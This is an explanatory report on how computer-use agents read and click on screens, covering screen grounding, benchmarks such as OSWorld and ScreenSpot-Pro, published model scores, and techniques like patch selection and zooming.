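# Screen Perception in Computer-Use Agents: Grounding, Task Success and User Trust

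## How a computer-use agent sees and operates a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface. It looks at the screen, clicks or types something, and looks again to see what happened. Most automation bypasses the screen. A programmer who wants two systems to exchange data normally uses an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. But plenty of software has no API, or has one that ordinary employees can't access, while nearly all of it has a screen because people have to use it. An agent that needs only the screen can in principle use any software a person can. Anthropic sells such an agent as Claude Cowork, OpenAI has built the ability into Codex, and OpenClaw is an open-source example.

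The drawback of working from screenshots is that the agent has to interpret them correctly. A program that calls an API usually gets an error message when a request fails, but an agent that clicks a greyed-out button gets another screenshot, almost identical to the last one, and has to infer that nothing happened.

An expense claim shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim a hotel expense through the company's web portal, which is about fifteen years old. The agent must pick the date of the stay from a pop-up calendar, choose an account code from a long drop-down list, attach the receipt and press Submit.

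### One turn of the loop

The core of the agent is a large language model that accepts images as well as text. A harness, which is an ordinary program, takes the screenshots and carries out the actions. Each turn, the harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model, along with the employee's request and some record of the steps so far. The model replies with a short text that names an action. Early in the expense claim, that might be `click(642, 318)`, which means to move the pointer to the spot 642 pixels from the left edge and 318 from the top, and press. The harness passes this to the operating system, which treats it like a click from a real mouse. The harness then waits a moment and takes a new screenshot to start the next turn.

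If the previous action worked, the new screenshot shows a calendar below the date field. The agent has to find the 14th, click it, and check in the next screenshot that the field reads 14 March and not 13 March. A person does this in a second or two, hardly noticing the separate steps, but the agent needs two or three turns. The whole claim, which the employee would describe as four actions, takes the agent perhaps a dozen turns.

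Some of those turns can use the keyboard instead. With the account-code list open, the agent might type the first digits of the code and press Enter. It then doesn't have to click a thin row in a long list, but the keystrokes go to whichever field has keyboard focus. If the earlier click landed just outside the list, the digits may end up in another field or have no effect.

The agent cannot see what happens between screenshots. If the portal needs three seconds to open the calendar and the harness waits only one, the next screenshot shows the form unchanged, and the agent has to decide whether its click missed or the page is slow. Some harnesses also let the model send several actions in one turn, which saves time and money because the model processes fewer screenshots. However, the model then has to choose the later actions by guessing what the first one did.

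### Pixels, accessibility tree, page code

The simplest input is a screenshot. It shows what a person would see, in the same arrangement, and works for any program that draws to a screen. It omits anything out of view, such as the part of the form below the edge of the window. While the account-code list is closed, the screenshot shows one code and a small arrow, but not the other hundred or so codes. It also does not label what it shows, so the agent must infer that a grey rectangle is a button and that the grey means it will not respond.

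Many programs also expose an accessibility tree, a structured list of their controls meant for the screen readers that blind people use. An entry typically gives a control's role (button), name (Submit) and state (disabled), and often its position, so the agent doesn't have to guess them. But the quality of the tree depends on the program's developers. In an old portal, the calendar icon may well be an unnamed image, and the calendar itself a grid of numbers that doesn't indicate the month. Scanned receipts, charts and anything else the program draws as an image tend to appear as one blank item or not at all. The tree also conveys little of the layout, which matters when a form has two date fields and only their placement shows which one is for the hotel.

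On the web, an agent can also read the page's code. In most old portals, this would include every account code, even those in the closed list. But the code also contains a great deal that is not on the screen. An error message may be in the code from the start, hidden until something goes wrong, and an agent that reads only the code could mistake it for a current error. The code also does not include anything outside the page. When the agent clicks the button to attach a receipt, for example, the window for choosing a file belongs to the browser and the operating system, so it is not in the page's code. Desktop programs have no page code at all.

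An agent can combine these inputs, but the best ones mostly don't. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results of a widely quoted test of short desktop tasks, as of 7 August 2026, and records whether each agent used the accessibility tree. No entry that scored above 50% used it. One small model that did, AutoGLM-OS-9B from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, scored 47.3% in August 2025, and a version from the following month scored 48.0% without it. These results show that an agent can score well working from pixels, but they don't prove that the tree would be useless to a stronger model, since hardly anyone has entered one that uses it.

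Another shortcut is to avoid the screen where possible and have the agent write and run code. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three of them (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5) scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. When code tools replaced the browser, the top models gained two or three points and the cost fell to between a third and a half of the browser cost. For spreadsheets, then, working through the screen is now mainly a more expensive way to do the same job. The agent still has to read the screen to use the expense portal, which has no other interface.

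### Planner and grounder

Once the agent has decided to open the calendar, it has to find the calendar icon. Researchers call this step screen grounding, which means mapping a described target, such as "the calendar icon beside Date of stay", to the right place on the current screen. Some agents use one model to choose the action and locate its target, while others use separate models.

In the divided design, a planner, usually a large general model, looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words. A grounder, usually a much smaller model trained specially in pointing, takes that description and the same screenshot and returns the coordinates. This design made sense in 2025, when strong general models could work out what to do but then click in the wrong place. On Yutori's table, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 alone reached 23.0% with a limit of 100 steps. Paired with Jedi-7B,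 a small grounder from Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong, it reached 51.0%. With a limit of 15 steps, the scores were 9.1% and 42.4%, a proportionally larger gap. The pair ran inside its own agent framework, with its own prompts, so the grounder can't account for the whole difference, but it probably accounts for a good share.

The weak spot is the handover from planner to grounder, because the planner's phrase is the grounder's only information about the task. If the portal has one calendar icon for the start of the trip and another for the hotel stay, and the planner writes "click the calendar icon", the grounder has to pick one with nothing in its input to indicate which is correct.

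A single model that both plans and points avoids handover errors, and single models have since outscored the 2025 pairs by a wide margin. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, from pixels alone and without writing code. Size is not the only factor, since Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from the French firm H Company, scored 80.4% with only 35 billion parameters. Frameworks that add other components to a model still hold first place, with Intelligence Indeed's agent at 90.2%, but every framework above 70% also lets its agent run code, so their lead is weak evidence of which agent reads the screen best. Errors are harder to diagnose in a single model, though. When a divided agent clicks the wrong icon, an engineer can read the planner's phrase and see which half failed. A single model may output only a pair of coordinates, which makes it much less clear whether it chose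 the wrong target or missed the right one.

### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

Most of the numbers in this field come from two families of benchmarks. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the older one, OSWorld, in 2024. It has 369 tasks in a real desktop environment with programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. At the end, a script checks the state of the machine and marks the task as passed or failed. The task success rate is the percentage of tasks passed. People scored 72.36%, and the best model at the time scored 12.24%.

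OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the same test, and the OSWorld team checks its results. In the first results, from July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among single models, at 43.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% by the end of October, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% nine months later. This is above the human score from 2024, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because the repairs changed the test.

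Small differences in this table deserve little weight because most entries, including the top ones, come from a single run. H Company's model had two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The step limit affects scores much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, so a score is hard to interpret without its step limit.

### OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 the old tasks had become too easy and, more importantly, too short. In June, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a successor, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the old tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. A tool call is a single request from the model to its harness, such as a click.

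One of the showcase tasks, an expense claim in an old portal, includes much that the simple version leaves out. The agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF, extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to ask the user, played by a simulator, about an inconsistency it can't resolve from the documents. The researchers host 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that every agent gets the same sites in the same state.

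The tasks are realistic, but perhaps a little less so than the paper's introduction suggests. It describes professional scenarios from expert interviews and trained annotators, but about 90% of the tasks came from a small in-house group of annotators, who learned unfamiliar professions from tutorials, documentation and trying out the software. Interviews with practitioners gave good material but cost too much to do at scale.

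The scores are easy to misread because there are two ways to calculate them. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, charts binary accuracy, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. An agent that fills in the expense claim correctly except for the account code might get a partial score of over 90% but zero for binary accuracy. Binary accuracy presumably matters more to the employee, because the accounts department will send the claim back.

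At release, the best performer was Claude Opus 4.8, run with maximum reasoning effort, several tool calls per turn and a limit of 500 steps. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab and its collaborators attribute the drop mainly to factors other than basic clicking.

### The scores since June

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is far above the 20.6% from June, but it includes partial credit and covers only the offline set, a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The results table states both limits, while the running text doesn't mention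 the partial credit.

The nearest earlier number is therefore the partial score of 54.8%, though the comparison is loose because the June figure covers all 108 tasks. OpenAI's table allows a closer comparison on the same subset, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5, the best listed rival, scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below Astra. Astra's gain in speed over OpenAI's previous model is more striking. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

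OpenAI's table doesn't give a full-completion rate for Astra. The rate can't be higher than Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6% on that subset, because every fully completed task also earns the maximum partial-credit score. It is probably a good deal lower, judging by the gap between the two measures in June.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) lists computer use among the model's largest gains and includes an OSWorld 2.0 evaluation. According to OpenAI, Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for that evaluation, so its result is not directly comparable with the official ones.

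Both laboratories have since announced newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better computer use at lower cost, and Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists vision among the improvements. The September scores therefore probably understate what the newest models can do. In shorter office tasks that Artificial Analysis ran, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was one of five models that lost no points to browser actions. Agents lost points on those tasks mostly by misreading values on the screen.

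## What screen grounding is and how it is measured

Screen grounding is the step from a described target to a place on the screen. It takes a screenshot and an instruction as input and usually returns one pair of pixel coordinates. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines it a little more broadly, as mapping an instruction and the current observation to an executable action, which includes dragging a slider or placing the cursor between two letters. Researchers measure clicking in the wrong place separately from misreading a value, and most of the measurement so far concerns clicking.

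Grounding starts only after a person or a planner has decided what to do. If the agent opens the calendar when it should have read the receipt first, it has made a planning mistake, even if it clicks accurately.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose the agent correctly identifies Submit as the button to press in the expense portal, but its click coordinates fall four pixels below the button's lower edge. This is an error of localisation, the spatial half of grounding.

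Now suppose the agent has to attach the receipt, and the toolbar shows a paperclip and a sheet of paper with an arrow. The agent clicks the exact centre of the sheet, which exports the claim as a PDF. It clicked accurately but chose the wrong icon, which is an error of element understanding. This semantic half of grounding means knowing what an element is, what it does and whether it is the intended one.

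The form also has a box marked "Paid personally", which must be ticked. The portal has already ticked it, but the tick is faint and the agent thinks the box is empty. The agent clicks the box accurately and so clears it. The employee would say that the agent misread the screen. The mistake is one of state perception, which means recognising the interface's current state. It is not strictly a grounding error, and a grounding test would record a success, because the agent was told to "click the box" and did so.

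When a model returns only coordinates, an outsider often can't tell a localisation error from one of element understanding.

### Hard cases for the definition

As with the two calendar icons, an instruction that fits two identical "Add receipt" buttons has no single right answer. Grounding is only well defined once the instruction adds something like "in the hotel row", and the agent then needs to understand the page layout. Xie and colleagues give the example of closing the top notification bar on a screen with several similar close buttons. In *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), by Li, Meng and colleagues, at least two annotators reviewed every item and resolved ambiguous instructions so that each had exactly one target. This makes scoring fair, but the benchmark never tests agents on the vague phrases that a planner might well produce.

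The definition still applies to an icon without a label, because there is one right place to click. The difficulty depends on the instruction. An agent can follow "Click the floppy disk" by recognizing the picture, but to follow "Click Save" it must also know that a floppy disk means saving, which the image doesn't show.

Elements hidden inside a menu are harder to handle. While the account-code list is closed, "click code 4100" has no correct point on the current screen. The sensible next action is to click the arrow that opens the list, but the instruction didn't ask for that. In an agent with a separate planner and grounder, the grounder should report that the target isn't visible and leave the next step to the planner. A single model that both plans and points may open the list, as the employee would want, but that click would fail a test whose only correct answer is a box around code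 4100.

Finally, the target may not exist. Xie and colleagues give the example of an instruction to open the Firefox browser on a screen with no Firefox icon. The correct output is a refusal, so a grounder that always returns coordinates will be wrong. In the portal, a planner might output an instruction to click "Save draft" because most forms have that button. If this form has only "Save and submit", clicking the closest match would submit the form instead of just saving it.

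### Point-in-box accuracy

The standard measure is simple. For each instruction, an annotator draws a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the target element. The model returns a point (x, y), which counts as a hit if it falls inside the box:

left ≤ x ≤ right and top ≤ y ≤ bottom

Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of instructions. If a model returns a box instead of a point, Li and colleagues count the centre of the box as the click.

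Suppose the Submit button runs from 600 to 700 pixels horizontally and from 700 to 730 vertically. A click at (602, 728), near a corner, scores the same as one in the middle. A click at (650, 733) is three pixels too low and scores zero, as does a click on the other side of the screen. This scoring matches how software behaves reasonably well, since a button usually responds the same way wherever it is clicked. The measure is also quick to compute and doesn't need a human or another model to judge the answers.

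The measure is simple, but it counts every miss equally. In the portal, a click on the blank background wastes a turn, while a click on "Delete claim" may destroy the employee's work. Whether a near miss is harmless depends on what lies next to the target. The ScreenSpot-Pro annotations can't be used to determine this, because each screenshot comes with one instruction and one target box, and nearby controls that would be harmful to click aren't marked.

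The measure also takes the instruction as given. In a benchmark, a person who knows the software usually writes it, but in a working agent the instruction often comes from a planner, whose phrasing varies from turn to turn. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording affects a model's accuracy. The researchers took 564 on-screen elements, each with its original instruction, and had GPT-4o write three more versions, which people checked to make sure they were equivalent and unambiguous. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, hit on some wordings and missed on others for 17.4% of the elements. The researchers' own model of the same size, trained on varied wordings to reduce this inconsistency, still did so for 14.8%. Larger models may well be more consistent.

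Changing the language of the instructions can lower scores more. Li and colleagues repeated their test with Chinese instructions, which GPT-4 translated and the researchers reviewed. On the same screenshots, the score of UGround, a specialist grounding model, fell from 16.5% to 7.7%, while the best model's score fell by only about two points.

Point-in-box accuracy also doesn't reward a model for declining to answer. If every instruction has a target, as in ScreenSpot-Pro, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Tuning a model to do well on such a test doesn't train it to report that a target is missing from the screen.

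### ScreenSpot-Pro

The first widely used test of this kind, ScreenSpot, came out in 2024 with 1,272 instructions on more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs. Some of its labels were ambiguous or wrong, and these were corrected by hand in a second version, ScreenSpot-v2 (*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, 2025). By 2025 good models scored around 90% on ScreenSpot-v2, which was rather easy because many of the screenshots were cropped to a small part of the screen.

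Li and colleagues built ScreenSpot-Pro to be harder and more like real work. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full screenshot, from 23 professional applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, across three operating systems. The researchers recruited people with at least five years' experience of the software and asked them to work as normal where possible. When they pressed a shortcut key, a tool captured the screen and let them draw the box and write the instruction immediately, so they didn't have to recall later what they had been doing. Reviewers then trimmed the boxes to the area that responds to a click.

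The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), 0.07% is about the area of a 76-pixel square, which a random click would hit about once in 1,400 tries.

In the first results, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored only 18.9%, and GPT-4o, then a leading general model, scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the targets that had some text on them but only 4.0% of the icons, which Li and colleagues defined as targets with no text label at all. They suggest that icons in professional software are hard partly because they have specialized meanings that rarely appear in the web pages on which most models train.

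Target size must also explain part of this gap, but it can't explain all of it. When Li and colleagues sorted the ScreenSpot-v2 targets by size, all four models they plotted became less accurate as the targets shrank, and icons tend to be small. But with a search method that crops the screenshot step by step, OS-Atlas-7B reached 64.1% on text and still only 22.4% on icons. The gap also appears on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test with much larger targets. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a bigger open model, found 98.5% of text targets on its desktop screens and 79.3% of icons and other graphical controls.

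In the search method, GPT-4o suggested where on the screen to look, and with its help OS-Atlas-7B rose from 18.9% to 48.1% overall. Cropping around the first guess and trying again, without GPT-4o, gave 40.2%. So GPT-4o could predict roughly where a target ought to be, even though it almost never hit one itself. This is fairly good evidence that a model can have one half of grounding without the other, and that in early 2025 general models mostly lacked localisation.

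### OSWorld-G

Xie and colleagues objected that the "extreme resolutions" in ScreenSpot-Pro rarely occur in typical computing environments. Li and colleagues had said that screens above 1080p were common among their annotators. Both can be true, but the objection is stronger because the annotators turned off monitor scaling, the setting that enlarges text and buttons on a high-resolution screen. Many people with a 4K monitor leave scaling on, so their buttons are bigger than the ones in the test.

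Xie and colleagues instead built OSWorld-G, a benchmark that uses ordinary screen sizes (720p and 1080p). Its 564 samples come from screenshots that earlier agents produced while attempting the OSWorld tasks, so they show states that agents actually reach. People who knew the software well wrote the instructions, drew the boxes and tested doubtful cases in the real program. This took about half an hour per sample, which partly explains why the benchmark is small.

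The samples carry tags for the abilities they need, and many need more than one:

| Ability | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 268 | Select "As Attachment" |
| Element recognition | 337 | Find Settings from a gear icon |
| Layout understanding | 252 | Close the top notification bar |
| Fine-grained manipulation | 154 | Put the cursor between a word and a number |
| Refusal | 54 | Open Firefox when it isn't on the screen |

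Models generally did best at text matching, less well at recognising elements and understanding layout, and worst at fine-grained manipulation. The order is much the same as in ScreenSpot-Pro, which is reassuring because the two tests were made very differently. Even on a normal screen, models have more trouble with symbols than with text, and the most trouble with very small regions.

Every sample also has a second instruction, reworded so that following it requires no knowledge of the software. Instead of "Save", it might describe a floppy disk at the left of the toolbar. Comparing results on the two wordings helps separate localisation from element understanding. If a model fails on the first wording but succeeds on the second, it can evidently locate the target but didn't know what the icon meant. Poor localisation is the more likely cause if it fails on both. Later papers often use only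 the reworded set, called OSWorld-G-R, so their scores reflect localisation more than element understanding.

The refusal results are the most worrying. Of the models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and their own ever declined an impossible instruction. Their own did so rarely, even though its training data included over 2.6 million examples of instructions paired with the wrong screenshot. The other models always clicked somewhere. The test had only 54 impossible instructions, too few to rank the models that do decline, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Neither OpenAI's September launch table nor Anthropic's June system card includes OSWorld-G, so their published grounding scores don't show whether the pattern still holds.

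### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen from under 20% to over 90% in less than two years. A model's score depends heavily on whether it had to answer from a single look at the image or could crop and enlarge it first. The benchmark's own site, the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025), collects results with greedy decoding, whereas the laboratories use their own settings. Under greedy decoding, the model always gives its most likely answer, so repeated tries don't improve its score.

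Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5 scored 87.3% without tools and 90.7% with Python and an image-cropping tool. Both figures are averages over five runs. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the highest scores across different effort settings, which is a little generous. OpenAI also lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, but according to a footnote the number comes from Mythos, and it matches Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.

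The tools raised the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 57.7% to 83.1%, according to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. Among small models, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% in October 2025 with a seven-billion-parameter model that narrows its focus in steps. BiGrounder, with four billion parameters, reached 66.6% in November 2026.

| Model | Without zooming | With zooming or tools | Source |
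|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GUI-Spotlight (7B) | | 52.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 83.1% | *Section 6* |
| BiGrounder-4B | 66.6% | | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 93.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 90.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | | OpenAI |

Mythos 5 scores eight points higher than Mythos Preview without tools, but slightly lower with them. Much of its apparent advantage in grounding probably comes from seeing a sharper image. Anthropic shrinks each screenshot to the largest size the model accepts, which was at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5. An icon 24 pixels wide on a 4K screen is therefore at most about 10 pixels wide for Mythos Preview and 16 for Mythos 5. With tools, both models can crop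 the original image, which largely removes Mythos Preview's handicap and Mythos 5's lead.

Differences between the top scores now mean little. With 1,581 instructions, a score near 93% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so Astra without tools and Mythos Preview with tools are effectively tied. Astra missed about 115 instructions, and some of those misses may be due to labeling errors, as in the original ScreenSpot. The table of contents of Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 no longer lists ScreenSpot-Pro but does list OSWorld 2.0. That would make sense if Anthropic considers ScreenSpot-Pro nearly saturated.

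### One click in one application

An agent that scores 92.7% misses about one target in fourteen on the benchmark, but it will miss far less often on most clicks in the expense portal. The benchmark's average is lower because it contains many small, obscure targets, where the misses are likely to cluster. The portal's Submit button is large and labeled, and it appears in a browser window on an ordinary screen, so almost any current model should hit it practically every time.

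The 7% miss rate may be too optimistic for a few controls. If the agent misreads an unlabelled icon in the portal's toolbar, it will probably misread it again next week, because the icon and the screen around it will look the same. For the employee, the miss rate on that control is then much closer to 100%.

The score for a particular application would be more useful, but even ScreenSpot-Pro can't measure it precisely. It has 64 targets from Excel, including 13 icons, and 34 from AutoCAD, including seven icons. If a model hit 60 of the 64 Excel targets, its true accuracy on such targets could plausibly be from 85% to 98%. Seven icons are too few to give a useful percentage. The overall scores that OpenAI and Anthropic publish can hide differences between applications, and past differences between settings have been large. On ScreenSpot-v2, OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, found 90.2% of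 text targets on desktop screens but 47.3% on phones.

None of these figures measures whether an agent handles the "Paid personally" box correctly. An agent with perfect grounding can still clear a box that was already ticked, press the wrong button because the planner's description fitted two, or click "Save and submit" because no better option was available.

A company could test its own portal instead, by asking the agent to point at a sample of controls without pressing them. If the agent hits 20 out of 20 randomly chosen controls, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 60 hits in a row would lower that limit to 5%.

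## How models locate an element on the screen, and why they miss

Most grounding models are vision-language models, which are language models with an added component for reading images. They produce a click the same way they produce a sentence, one piece of text at a time, with no separate mechanism for pointing. This process converts the target's position several times.

### From screenshot to coordinates

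The first conversion is scaling, which shrinks any screenshot that exceeds the model's pixel limit. For a screenshot W pixels wide and H pixels high, and a limit of P pixels, *MHVF* (2026), a recent zooming method, gives the scale as

scale = min(1, √(P / (W × H)))

Both sides of the image shrink by this factor. A screenshot within the limit keeps its size.

A vision encoder then divides the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a list of numbers that describes its contents. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba on which many recent grounders build, a patch is 16 pixels wide. The model merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *AdaGround*), so each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Tokens are the units a language model processes. Words and parts of words are also tokens, so the model can process the screenshot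 and the phrase "the calendar icon beside Date of stay" as one long sequence.

The model writes its answer from this sequence. UI-TARS 1.5, an open computer-use model from ByteDance, outputs each digit as a separate token. To write `click(642, 318)`, it outputs a 6, then a 4, then a 2, each time choosing a probable next token. The harness divides the coordinates by the scale to get the position on the real screen.

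*GUI-Actor* (2025), from Microsoft and two universities, criticises this procedure. Nothing in the model's design connects the number 642 with any patch, so the model has to learn the connection from many examples. It must also name a single pixel, although each of its tokens describes a whole block of them. Training usually treats one point as the only right answer, even though a click anywhere on the button would work. The usual training method also ignores distance. If the right answer is 642, then 643 and 942 each have one wrong digit, but 643 is one pixel off and 942 is 300 pixels off.

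### What scaling does to a small icon

Suppose the employee has a 4K monitor, 3,840 pixels wide, and the model accepts images 1,280 pixels wide. The software shrinks the screenshot to a third of its width and height. The model then points slightly to the right of the calendar icon's centre:

| | Reduced image | Real screen |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the screen | 1,280 px | 3,840 px |
| Width of the icon | 8 px | 24 px |
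| Distance from its centre to its edge | 4 px | 12 px |
| Error of the click | 5 px | 15 px |
| Distance past the edge | 1 px | 3 px |

The click misses because shrinking the image made the icon smaller without reducing the model's error. On the full-size image, a click with a 5-pixel error would have landed well inside the icon. Scaling the answer back up doesn't cause the miss, because it enlarges the icon and the error by the same factor.

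The icon is also hard to recognise at this size. Each visual token now covers 96 by 96 pixels of the real screen, and the icon fills only a sixteenth of that area, so the token mostly represents what surrounds it. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rises steeply until a target's shorter side spans about three tokens, then improves much less. The icon spans a quarter of a token, and would span only three-quarters of one at full resolution. It is no smaller than the median target in ScreenSpot-Pro. Targets of this size need to be enlarged, which a higher pixel limit alone won't do.

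The example is a hard case by the standards of late 2026. At Claude Mythos 5's limit of 2,576 pixels, a 5-pixel error becomes about 7.5 pixels on the real screen, so the click hits the target.

### Clicking one patch too low

Small targets don't explain every miss. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, tested the seven-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS 1.5 on images without clutter. Each image was 476 pixels square and plain grey, except for one coloured square that filled one cell of a 17-by-17 grid. The cells were 28 pixels wide to match the model's visual tokens. The model had to click on the square, which the instruction identified by colour. Five colours and 289 positions gave 1,445 images.

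The model hit the square in 413 of them, or 28.6%. In 837 images, or 57.9%, it clicked exactly one cell too low, and in another 76 it clicked two cells too low. (The abstract puts the failure rate at about 50%, but these counts put it at 71%.)

The researchers then looked for the point inside the model where the answer went wrong. They trained linear probes, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to recover the square's position just before the model wrote its coordinates. Around layer 14, halfway through the model, the probes found the true position with an average error under 10 pixels, close enough for a hit. They also replaced the activity for one image with that for another to see how the output changed. At the marker that opens the coordinates, the swap had its strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Over the last two layers, the model became highly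 confident in its digits, even when they were wrong.

So the middle layers seem to contain the right place, and the later layers turn it into the wrong numbers. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model learned this error from real interfaces. Menus open downwards and buttons often sit in vertical lists, so the element to click may usually be a little below the one that stands out. They didn't test this explanation, and they leave open whether the error comes from training or from the model's architecture.

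The bias is probably much weaker on real screens. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model's accuracy at 42.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. A constant shift of 28 pixels would move even a centred click off any target less than 56 pixels tall, which includes most targets in that benchmark. The more useful finding is that a model can encode the right position but confidently output a different one. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low wouldn't catch such an error.

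### Selecting patches directly

GUI-Actor avoids writing numbers. Where the coordinates would go, the model outputs a special marker. An added component compares the model's internal state at that marker with every patch of the screenshot and gives each patch a score s. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of patch i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The model clicks the area with the highest weight. In training, every patch that overlaps the target's bounding box counts as correct, so the model learns the whole area of a target such as a Submit button, not just its centre.

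This design also produces a ranked list of alternatives in a single pass. A second small model, the verifier, is shown the screenshot with one candidate circled at a time, and accepts the first one it rates as correct with enough confidence. Repeated answers from a coordinate-writing model are less useful as alternatives because they tend to be almost identical; in one example, they differed by a thousandth of the screen's width.

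GUI-Actor and a coordinate-writing model had the same base model and training data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor scored 40.7% and the other model 15.6%. On the larger targets of ScreenSpot-v2, the scores were closer, at 89.5% and 87.0%, which fits the idea that writing coordinates works worst for small targets. The verifier added another 3.5 points on ScreenSpot-Pro.

That comparison probably makes GUI-Actor look a little better than it is. UI-TARS-7B, which writes coordinates and started from the same base model, scored 35.7%, though it was trained on much more data. Models seem able to learn to write coordinates, but they need more examples to do it. BiGrounder, which also writes coordinates but uses a newer base model, has since scored well above GUI-Actor. Selecting patches also limits precision, since a patch is coarse for a task like placing the cursor between two letters. On a set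 of 49 live Windows tasks, GUI-Actor with GPT-4o as planner completed 12.2%, so better pointing alone wasn't enough for most of them.

### Zooming in and looking again

Zooming deals with the scaling problem more directly. The model guesses a location, the software crops the original screenshot around that guess and enlarges the crop, and the model answers again.

Suppose the piece begins 2,400 pixels from the left of the real screen and 600 from the top, and the software enlarges it to four times its width and height. If the model clicks at (200, 120) in the enlarged piece, the position on the real screen is (2,400 + 200/4, 600 + 120/4), or (2,450, 630). A 5-pixel error in the enlarged piece is an error of 1.25 pixels on the real screen, compared with 15 in the earlier example.

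Zooming in on the model's first guess can fail when that guess is wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, the instruction was "delete file or folder", but the model first guessed a file tab in a code editor in the background, so the simple method zoomed in on the wrong window. Their own search method, ScreenSeekeR, asks GPT-4o where the button ought to be and what is likely to be next to it. A "new" button, for example, is often near "delete". The grounder looks for these regions and neighbours, and the search narrows to the area that best matches them. In this case it went from the file window to the bar at the top and then to the button. *GUI-Lens* (2026) instead lets the model choose each region to enlarge, so the view doesn't depend on a provisional click.

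Zooming in too far cuts out context that helps to identify the target, which is why OS-Atlas-7B scored 25.1% with pieces 512 pixels wide and 40.2% with pieces 1,024 pixels wide. A very large piece, however, leaves the target too small. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) sets the size according to how uncertain the model's first guesses are. AdaGround has the model estimate the target's size, then enlarges the piece until the target should span three tokens, by a factor of at most four. It also gets a second answer from a crop of fixed size. If the two answers differ, it marks each with a circle, asks the model whether each is correct, and keeps the one the model accepts with more confidence.

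AdaGround raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 55.3% to 75.9% without any training. The fixed crop alone accounted for most of that gain, reaching 73.9%. The refinements added the last two points but required three to four times as much image processing as the fixed crop, and about four times as long if the calls ran one after another. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are large, AdaGround brought no significant gain over a single look, so an agent should probably zoom only when the target is small.

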